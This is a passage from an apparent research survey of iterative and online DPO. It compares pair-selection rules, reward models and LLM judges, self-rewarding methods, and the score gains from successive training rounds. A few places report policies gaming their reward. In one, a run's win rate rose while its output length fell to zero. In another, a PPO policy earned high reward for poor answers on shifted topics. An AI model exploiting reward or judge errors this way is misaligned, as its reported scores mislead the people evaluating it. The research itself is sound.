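| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend putting more of the budget into early rounds, because a better policy after the first round generates better data for later rounds. The reasoning is sensible, and Kim and colleagues' theoretical work also supports using many pairs at the start, but the evidence is weak. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the largest difference in the GPT-4 column is barely more than one standard error.

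The design may also make close pairs look more useful than they are. PairRM replaces human labelers and is also one of the two judges, so every label is correct by its standard, even on near ties. Human labelers would disagree on many of these. GPT-4's judgments also favored small margins, which is a partial check.

### Active selection against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about selecting pairs. The study used online DPO, with fresh responses at every step, to train four small models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. One arm picked pairs at random. The other used active selection, first keeping the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable and then picking the pairs with the largest margins among those. Both arms had the same prompts, starting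 model, number of labels and number of training steps (625), and the results are averages over three runs.

The win rates below are against the SFT model, as judged by the labeler. Because a policy can overfit to the labeler's preferences, Oh and colleagues also tracked the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task and labeler | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
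|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver 7B | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With the GPT-5 models as labelers, random selection won more often than active selection in every test. In the first row, active selection left the policy no better than the SFT model. For the same number of labels, active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of sampling and training, 181 seconds compared with 9.

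The last two rows show runs that collapsed. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver 7B, a safety-focused reward model, the policy's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such failures, since it avoided them for Gemma on the harmlessness task. But in their results on general instructions, with the weak reward model DeBERTa as the labeler, the active runs for Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on average and the random ones did not. With three runs per setting, a single collapse can decide the average, so it is hard to say which method is safer.

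These results conflict less with those of Yang and colleagues than the titles suggest. The active rule kept the pairs with the largest margins, and Yang and colleagues had also found that choice worse than random selection. Oh and colleagues did not test the smallest margins. Their first stage may also have affected the results, because it measures unpredictability by the total log-probability of whole responses, which favors prompts that get long answers.

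Yang and colleagues trace the preference for large margins to earlier work on active selection, which assumed training from a base model on a tiny dataset, where large margins produce large updates. Neither their experiment nor Oh and colleagues' fits that description. Margins could also be more informative in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because the policy had already gone through a round of DPO and its margins reflected learned preferences. In Oh and colleagues' runs, the policy began as a copy of the reference model, so its DPO margins started at zero.

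### Narrowing the gap over rounds

A third experiment varied the gap on a schedule. Xu, Liu and colleagues removed the labeler. They asked the policy for a response that deserved 10 out of 10 and used it as the chosen one, then asked for a response that deserved a lower score and used it as the rejected one. On average, an independent reward model rated responses higher when the requested score was higher.

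Starting from a Mistral 7B model that had already had preference training, they raised the score requested for the rejected response from 3 to 5 to 7 over three rounds. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 23.4 to 24.2 to 25.9. When the requested score stayed at 3, the AlpacaEval 2 score went from 23.4 to 22.8 to 23.7. They argue that a policy soon learns to separate good responses from poor ones and needs harder comparisons to keep improving.

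The final difference of 2.2 points comes from one run per schedule, and a score near 25 has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Raising the requested score also made the rejected responses better, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a narrower gap from that of more plausible rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues kept a wide gap and still gained by avoiding the worst responses, which points to the second explanation.

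### Two kinds of gap

Much of the disagreement about wide and narrow gaps comes from using "gap" for two quantities. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the two responses according to the labeler, while Yang and colleagues measured it according to the policy. *Less is More* (2025) found that the two gaps are only weakly correlated, and that the policy and a reward model separate many pairs strongly but in opposite directions. A pair can therefore have a wide gap for the labeler and a narrow one for the policy, which means that its label is reliable and the policy can still learn from it.

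Huang, Wu and colleagues turned this into a selection rule. They score each pair by subtracting the size of the policy's margin from the size of the labeler's gap, then keep the pairs with the highest scores. A pair with a labeler gap of 3.1 and a policy margin of 0.2 scores 2.9, while a pair where both are 0.2 scores zero. The rule also removes some of the labeler's worst errors. The mislabeled pair described earlier has a gap of 6.2 and a policy margin of 5.5 in the opposite direction, so it scores only 0.7, below the dataset average of about 1.3.

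They tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B by keeping 40% of an existing dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Selecting pairs with wide labeler gaps and selecting pairs with narrow policy margins each did better than keeping a random 40%. Combining the two criteria did best, beating random selection on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. Most of these runs used SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

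The advantage was smaller with DPO than with SimPO. In a second experiment, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 pairs and added 10,000 more. With SimPO, pairs that their rule selected from prompts the model had rewritten gave a score of 43.8, compared with 35.8 for unselected pairs from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the scores were 42.8 and 42.7.

Differences in the settings therefore explain most of the conflict. Wide gaps in the labeler's scores help if the rejected response is not an outlier, and narrow margins under the policy help after some preference training. The combined rule needs a score for every candidate, so it suits reward models that take little compute, while Yang and colleagues' rule is designed for expensive human labels. It is unknown whether pairs with the smallest margins would still beat random pairs when the policy generates new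 pairs at every step, but the DPO result from Huang, Wu and colleagues suggests the effect would be small.

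## Comparisons of reward models and language-model judges

No pairing rule corrects the labeler's errors, so a poor labeler can spoil well-chosen pairs. Guo and colleagues found that online DPO performed worse than offline DPO when a smaller model did the labeling. Most experiments use either a reward model or a language-model judge as the labeler. The two differ in cost, in accuracy on the current policy's responses, and in how easily developers can change which responses the labeler prefers.

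### What a label costs

To build a reward model, developers usually take a fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Scoring a response then takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the network). The model scores each response independently, so $n$ responses take $n$ passes, and sorting the scores identifies the best and worst.

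A pairwise judge reads a prompt with two responses and chooses between them, often by comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters A and B. The choice doesn't directly show how either response compares with a third, so ranking $n$ responses can take all $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Finding only the best and the worst takes about $3n/2 - 2$ comparisons if the choices never form a cycle. Each comparison also covers about twice as much text as scoring a single response, and canceling position bias takes a second comparison with the order swapped.

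In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use what they call ranked pairing to reduce the number of comparisons. The judge compares each response with an empty one, and they rank the responses by how strongly the judge prefers them to the empty one. They then pair the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and the judge compares only those pairs.

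Judges can also grade one response at a time, which makes the number of evaluations proportional to $n$ again. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has the judge write a justification of up to 100 words before each score, and averages three scores per response because single scores vary. The table counts evaluations per prompt, with each pair judged in only one order.

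| Labeler | 2 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Judge, three grades per response | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Pairwise judge, best and worst only | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| Pairwise judge, ranked pairing | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Pairwise judge, every pair | 1 | 28 | 120 |

A reward model and a judge that outputs a single letter each need one pass, while a judge that writes a justification generates perhaps a hundred tokens, one after another. People find comparing two answers easier than writing one, but Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that a language model can need more compute to label a pair than to write a response, because labeling requires processing the prompt and both responses.

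A language-model judge is easier to redirect than a reward model because developers can edit its instructions, as Guo and colleagues did to get shorter responses. Teaching a reward model a new preference normally takes new preference data and more training, but developers can adjust its scores by arithmetic. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 for every character in a response, which made the trained policy's answers 42% shorter and raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3 to 38.1. Its score on Arena-Hard, which they ran without length correction, fell from 29.1 to 22.1. They prefer labeling with a reward model over a pairwise model partly because such adjustments are easy and partly because comparing many responses in pairs takes more computation.

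### Trained and prompted labelers

Dong and colleagues tested labelers on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the labeler picks the better response, so guessing would give about 50. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct in three ways: as a prompted judge, as a reward model trained on a broad mix of public preference data, and as a pairwise model trained on the same mix. The last row shows UltraRM-13B, an older reward model.

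| Labeler | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairwise model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |

The prompted model did worse than guessing on the hard chat pairs, and training improved it in every category. The two trained versions performed similarly except on reasoning, where seeing both solutions at once may make an error easier to spot. The comparison covers only one small judge, though, whereas many online experiments prompt a judge far larger than the policy.

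In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Zhai and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for the pairwise format. They trained a reward model and a pairwise judge on the same share of two human preference datasets, one for helpfulness and one for summarization. With 2% of the data, the judge was right 57% of the time on helpfulness and 62% on summarization, compared with 53% and 57% for the reward model. With all of the data, the judge scored 70% and 71%, and the reward model 62% and 70%. Without training, neither did much better than chance, and most scores were below it.

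The quality of the labeler affects the quality of the policy. When Dong and colleagues repeated their iterative DPO run with UltraRM-13B as the labeler, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 31.3 to 20.7, below the 22.5 they got from offline DPO on a fixed dataset. The policy also wrote longer answers. UltraRM-13B's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with response length, compared with 0.06 for their own reward model. UltraRM-13B may also have preferred code with many comments, which look helpful but add little.

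Training with UltraRM-13B reached a lower loss than training with the other reward model. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM-13B's preferences were more consistent and easier to learn, so a low training loss is not evidence of a good labeler. The two reward models differ in size, underlying model and training data, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most.

In Oh and colleagues' pair-selection experiments, the runs that collapsed also had small reward models as labelers, not GPT-5 models, though the policies and tasks were not fully matched across labelers.

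### Graded scores and binary choices

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared two ways of getting preference labels from the same judge. In one, the judge scored each response, and the higher score decided the label. In the other, it saw both responses and picked one. They measured how often each method's labels agreed with human preferences for ten judges and three tasks, with 1,000 test pairs per task.

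| Judge | Summaries, graded | Summaries, choice | Helpfulness, graded | Helpfulness, choice | Harmlessness, graded | Harmlessness, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 65.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 73.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 55.6% |

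Judges agreed with people more often when grading than when choosing in all 28 comparisons with valid results. Some gaps are far smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points, but several are very large, especially on harmlessness. Larger judges generally did better, and the improvement with size was greater for grading than for choosing.

Part of this advantage may come from position bias. For binary choices, He and colleagues measured agreement in each response order and averaged the two figures, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 50%, even if its probabilities separated the responses well. Averaging those probabilities across both orders before choosing a label, as Guo and colleagues did, would remove some of that error. Grading avoids position bias because the judge sees one response at a time.

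They then used graded scores in training. Their method, direct advantage regression (DAR), fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives each one a weight of

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{a/(a+b)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A}{a+b}\right).$$

Here $A$ is how far the response scored above the average for its prompt, normalized across the batch. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ set the strength of two KL penalties, one for moving away from the SFT model and one for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that the policy already produces much more often than the reference model does.

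The policy was Qwen2 7B, the labeler was Qwen2 72B, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. On summarization, DAR won 98.3% of comparisons with the reference model, compared with 78.5% for online DPO trained on binary choices. The gaps were smaller on helpfulness (92.7% for DAR and 89.8% for online DPO) and harmlessness (85.8% and 83.6%). DAR's higher win rate on helpfulness did not come from longer responses, since its responses averaged 362 characters and online DPO's averaged 654.

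These results do not isolate the value of graded scores, because the training method changed along with the labels. A standard reinforcement learning method that also used graded scores finished within two points of online DPO on every task. However, all the methods with graded scores learned faster, needing three to five times fewer labels than the DPO-style methods.

DAR may also use less of the detail in the grading than its design suggests. In the helpfulness tests, it worked best with $a + b = 0.05$ and a limit of 20 on each weight. Leaving the first factor aside, any response that scores more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches that limit, and one that scores 0.15 below gets a weight of only 0.05. The weights therefore nearly divide responses into two groups, above and below average.

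Zhai and colleagues kept the strength of preference in a DPO-style loss by using the probability the judge gives to the letter A as the target $p$ in the loss given earlier for an uncertain labeler. If the judge gives A a probability of 70%, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. In their tests on the 1.1-billion-parameter model, this loss did better than IPO, and the ordinary DPO loss was ineffective.

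### When the policy outgrows the labeler

A reward model learns from a fixed dataset, usually of responses that other models wrote. As in offline DPO, the policy's responses gradually move away from that data during training. Sampling new responses from the current policy keeps the preference pairs close to what the policy produces, but it doesn't ensure that the reward model labels them accurately.

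New human labels on the latest policy's responses would fix this, and Dong and colleagues cite the Claude and Llama 2 projects as examples, but open projects can rarely afford such labeling. Dong and colleagues instead rely on the conjecture that a reward model generalizes better than a policy trained on the same data, because telling a good response from a bad one is easier than writing a good one.

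In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how often DPO policies and separate reward models picked the preferred response in a pair. A DPO policy's score for a response is its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Lin and colleagues trained the policies and reward models on the same preference data, using three underlying models with two to seven billion parameters.

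On held-out pairs from the training dataset, a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across the distribution shifts tested, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. It was also less accurate when only the prompts changed and when only the model writing the responses changed.

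The choice of labeler also affected training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on prompts from a different source. With the separate reward model as labeler, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 10.1 to 13.6 and then 13.9. With the implicit reward, it rose to 11.0 and then 11.1. The final gap is about twice the standard error of a single score.

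A separate reward model can also fail under distribution shift. Zhai and colleagues trained one on a general helpfulness dataset, then used it to train a policy with PPO on questions about baking and academic life. The policy earned high rewards for poor responses. Their method, which used a pairwise judge, did not show this failure, but it also used a different training algorithm.

### Models that judge their own responses

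Letting the policy do the labeling can keep the labeler up to date. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. To build the grading examples, they had a fine-tuned model score responses and kept only the evaluations that ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

In each round, Yuan and colleagues had the policy write four responses to every new prompt and grade them from 0 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. They paired the highest-scored response with the lowest, dropped pairs with equal scores, and trained on 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 9.9 for the fine-tuned model to 15.4 after the first round and 20.4 after the second. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second-round model beat the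 first-round model 47.7% of the time, lost 12.5%, and tied the rest.

The policy improved in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the weak results on mathematics and proposes having the model judge each reasoning step.

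Yuan and colleagues report that the model's judging improved along with its answers. They compared its scores with human rankings of held-out responses from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers. The comparison shows that preference training did not damage the model's judging and probably improved it, but it does not measure how accurately the model judges its own latest responses, which is what matters for the next round.

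In principle, self-labeling can also entrench mistakes. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that using one model both to write responses and to reward them makes it hard to ensure accurate rewards. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme version in which the reward is simply the log-probability that the current policy gives to a response, and the current policy is also the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

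$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\exp\!\big(\log\pi_t(y|x)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the policy starts by giving the better of two responses a 60% chance, that chance rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, but if it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and 4%. Each round makes the response the policy already favored more likely, even if it is the worse one. A judge prompted with grading instructions can disagree with the policy's probabilities, so self-rewarding with such a judge need not behave this way.

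Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method from Wu and colleagues, is designed to keep the judge improving. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the labels and lets the policy exploit its errors. In Meta-Rewarding, the model writes responses, judges them, and also acts as a meta-judge that compares its own evaluations. Iterative DPO then trains it to both write and judge better. The method also corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Because the same model fills all three roles, an error it makes in all of them can survive.

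### DPO's implicit reward as a labeler

A policy trained with DPO can use its implicit reward to label its own responses without a judging prompt. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) sample 16 responses per prompt, score each by the log-ratio of its probabilities under the current and previous policies, and pair the best with the worst. This takes two forward passes per response but no extra model.

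The raw implicit reward strongly favored longer responses. In the first round, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length, setting its strength to make the two responses' lengths as similar as possible, and this cut the average difference to 21 characters. They also mixed in pairs from the original dataset, and an equal mix of new and original pairs worked best for Zephyr.

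They compared the method with further training on the original pairs and with self-judging, in which the policy graded responses without special training as a judge. Both policies had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Labels | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
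| Before training | 12.7 | | 18.2 | |
| Original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Self-judging | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| Implicit reward | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The implicit reward did best in every round. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that self-judging did little for Llama 3 because whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good responses. Much of the gain from the implicit reward depended on the length penalty. With no original pairs included, Zephyr scored 18.9 after one round with the penalty and 13.3 without it. The researchers saw no further improvement after three rounds.

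The direction of improvement is set by the first DPO run. If $\pi_0$ is the original reference and $\pi_1$ the policy after that run, the implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. Suppose the new labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for this reward, and $\pi_1$ becomes the reference. The next ideal round then ends at

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0},$$

which repeats the change from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$. In this ideal case, the method amounts to training on the original preferences with a moving reference, or equivalently with a smaller $\beta$. Any further benefit must come from what the ideal case leaves out, such as correcting how the first run's preferences carried over to the policy's own responses.

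Chen, Liu and colleagues also checked label accuracy on 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, using GPT-4o's choices as the standard. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them. A separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 preference pairs on 65.6%. Early in training, when every pair has about equal weight, each wrong label roughly cancels a correct one, so raising accuracy from 62.4% to 69.8% raises the net share of correct labels from 25% to 40%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the implicit reward's advantage over the second reward model is uncertain.

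This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found separate reward models more accurate under shift, but the two experiments tested different shifts. Chen, Liu and colleagues used prompts from the policy's training dataset and responses from the policy itself. Lin and colleagues tested accuracy on new prompts or other models' responses, and their iterative run used new prompts. An implicit reward may therefore label well on data close to its training data and poorly on data further from it. The length penalty and the inclusion of the original pairs may also explain why Chen, Liu and colleagues got better results in training.

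### A judge stronger than the teacher

A strong judge can improve a policy just by transferring some of its own ability. Sharma and colleagues tested whether training a model on the judge's labels improves it more than training it to imitate the judge's responses. They used prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and started from several open models. In the usual setup, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, they paired a GPT-3.5 response with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 or Claude label which was better, and trained the model on those labels with DPO.

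Preference training on pairs labeled by GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models, compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses alone. But when Sharma and colleagues skipped preference training and fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts, the models did as well or better. Preference training also added little or nothing when GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning responses and labeled the pairs. The pattern was the same with Claude. The gains from AI feedback thus came mostly from using a judge that was stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning responses.

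They illustrate the mechanism with a problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher from 500,000 examples gave a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 labeled pairs of the student's own responses, because those pairs contained hardly any excellent responses to reinforce, another case of the coverage problem. They expect that preference learning could do better if the student sometimes wrote better responses than the teacher.

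The experiment used a single round of offline DPO, and one response in each pair came from the teacher, so it does not rule out gains from several rounds of fresh pairs. It does provide a baseline that most online studies lack. If a judge is much stronger than the policy, fine-tuning on the judge's own responses may produce the same improvement more efficiently. That option is unavailable when the labeler is a reward model, which cannot write responses, or when no available teacher is better than the policy.

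### When the labeler is also the evaluator

A policy trained on one model's preferences tends to score well when the same model evaluates it, even where those preferences are wrong. The table lists the labeler and evaluator used in several experiments.

| Experiment | Labeler | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 models | Gemini Pro and human raters |
| Sun and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
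| Yang and colleagues | PairRM | PairRM and GPT-4 |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-5 models or small reward models | The labeler, plus standard benchmarks |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy | GPT-4 and the authors |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | The policy's implicit reward | GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude | The labeler |

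Guo and colleagues have the strongest check, because their human raters also favored online training. Yuan and colleagues' check is weaker because the researchers themselves were the human raters. He and colleagues used a judge from a different developer for their main results, but Qwen2 72B was both labeler and evaluator in the experiments that tuned DAR's settings.

A judge that differs from the reward model is not necessarily independent of it. GPT-4 produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, the source of the reward signal in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Chen, Liu and colleagues. A GPT-4 model also scores AlpacaEval 2, so a policy can score higher there by learning GPT-4's preferences through the reward signal. Chen, Liu and colleagues' Arena-Hard results provide a partial check because they used Mistral Large as the judge. After two rounds, the implicit reward still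 led to higher scores than self-judging, 18.5 to 13.5 for Zephyr and 39.1 to 28.0 for Llama 3.

The settings of a single judge can change a model's score. Dong and colleagues scored the same trained model at 31.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with one configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge and 37.2 with another, a gap larger than many differences between published methods. They found that the second configuration agreed better with human evaluation.

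Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model and prompt to label preference pairs and to evaluate the trained models. This gave preference training an advantage, because it optimized the same preferences that the evaluation measured. Plain fine-tuning still matched it, so the shared judge strengthens their conclusion. In most other studies, a shared judge favors the method under test. Math problems avoid this bias because a program can check the answers.

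## Measurements over successive rounds

Scores taken after each round of iterative DPO show directly whether new pairs keep helping. Researchers have published only a few such series, most with two to four rounds. In nearly all of them, the first round brings most of the improvement, and by the third or fourth the gain is too small to distinguish from noise. This stall could come from labeler errors, uninformative pairs, a shortage of new prompts or several other causes, and the scores alone do not show which.

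### Scores by round

Xu, Lee and colleagues ran two rounds and evaluated on AlpacaFarm, where a language-model judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO as a baseline for their own method, POWER-DL. They split the UltraFeedback prompts so that each round used new ones.

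In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained on questions with known answers from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. *TPMM-DPO* gives win rates against the SFT model for three rounds, once with clean labels and once with each label having a 10% chance of being flipped.

| Experiment and test | Model | Labeler | Prompts per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
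|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Lee and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Llama 7B | People, then a reward model | 10,000, then 20,000 more | 36.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | | |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reward model | About 20,000, all new | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama 2 70B Chat | Answer checker | 7,500, repeated | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
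| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 70B Chat | Answer checker | 7,700, repeated | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | Llama 2 70B Chat | Answer checker | 7,500, repeated | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | |
| *TPMM-DPO*, clean labels | Llama 3.2 3B | People, then a reward model | 12,000, repeated | 50.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | |
| *TPMM-DPO*, 10% flipped | Llama 3.2 3B | People, then a reward model | 12,000, repeated | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | |

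In the runs of three or more rounds with clean labels, the first round accounts for 59% to 79% of the total gain. The chat experiment by Kim and colleagues fits the same pattern, with gains of 7.8, 3.4 and 2.2 points. The exceptions are runs of only two rounds. Llama 3 gained 9.4 points and then 10.5 when Sun and colleagues trained it twice on its own responses, and the self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues gained about 5 points in each round.

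The gains from the last round in the table are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. GSM8K and ARC-Challenge each have roughly a thousand test questions, so their scores have a standard error of about 1 point, and the last round added half a point on both. On AlpacaEval 2, the last round added 0.2 points, and the standard error is up to 1.7 points. The scores show that progress slowed, but they are too imprecise to show whether it stopped.

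"Round 1" also means two different things. Xu, Lee and colleagues and *TPMM-DPO* both started with human-labeled pairs from an existing dataset, so their first round is ordinary offline DPO, and they first used the policy's own responses in round 2. In the other experiments, the policy wrote the responses from round 1.

### Fresher pairs or more pairs

In experiments by Xu, Lee and colleagues, a second round of DPO raised the win rate by 3.4 points, averaged over three training runs, but the newer pairs were not the only change. The round also added 20,000 prompts to the original 10,000, and a reward model replaced the human labelers, pairing the best of four responses with the worst. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. A second round also improved all three versions of another loss they tested, by 1.8 to 2.7 points, so the benefit was not specific to DPO.

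A control run would separate the effect of fresh pairs from the effect of more pairs. The SFT model would write the responses to the 20,000 new prompts, the same reward model would label them, and training would proceed as before. The two runs would differ only in which model wrote the new responses.

Pang and colleagues came closer to this control. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, graded them by their final answers, and formed up to ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. One round of training on these pairs gave 73.1% accuracy. When they doubled the number of pairs per problem, one round gave 74.8%, while two ordinary rounds gave 78.0%. More pairs can account for about 1.7 of the 4.9 points that the second round added, leaving about 3.2 that may come from the updated model. The extra pairs came from the same 7,500 problems, though, so this comparison does not test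 the effect of more prompts.

The remaining 3.2 points come from more than fresh pairs, because each round also used the previous policy as its reference model. In the ideal case, two rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round with half the $\beta$. Pang and colleagues considered $\beta = 0.05$ as well as 0.1 when tuning this setting and kept 0.1, which suggests that a weaker penalty in a single round would not have produced the same gain.

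Their scores also come from a modified loss, which adds a reward for making the chosen response more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response and $\alpha = 1$. Without the added term, DPO on the same first-round pairs reached only 61.8% on GSM8K, and on MATH it left the model at 12.4%, no better than before training. Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions as it trained. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions reached 65.2%, so neither part of the loss came near the 73.1% of the two together. Plain iterative DPO might have stalled much earlier on these problems.

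Rashidinejad and Tian's results are less favorable to multiple rounds. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a single round of DPO on the whole prompt set, for which the policy wrote five responses per prompt and a reward model chose the best and the worst. The model scored 44.2, compared with 42.4 after three rounds that each used a third of the prompts. The difference is about one standard error, so it does not show that one round is better, but splitting the prompts brought no visible benefit. Rashidinejad and Tian divided a fixed number of prompts among the rounds, whereas Pang and colleagues reused every prompt in every round, so their second round doubled the amount of sampling.

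### Runs of four or more rounds

The longest DPO series, up to six rounds, is in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe in words what another model's internal activations represent. Each round starts from the last round's model. The descriptions captured both the gist and the details much better after the first few rounds and only slightly better after that, while repetition within each description kept growing. The researchers therefore chose the model from the round that did best on validation data instead of the last one.

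*ImProver 2* (2026) uses rounds of preference optimization to teach a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs. Of the three properties measured in the rewritten proofs, one peaked in the second round and two in the third. Results then leveled off or got worse, even though training kept pairs from earlier rounds. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that once the model had learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting, later samples contained fewer new ones.

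In two studies from neighboring areas, performance peaked after three rounds. In *BideDPO* (2025), an image generator improved through three rounds of DPO and slipped slightly in the fourth. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) repeatedly retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on data built from its own attempts at problems. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1% over three rounds, then fell to 61.0% in the fourth. This method differs from iterative DPO, but both need new samples and another training run every round, so computation grows in proportion to the number of rounds while the gains shrink. The paper recommends one or two rounds.

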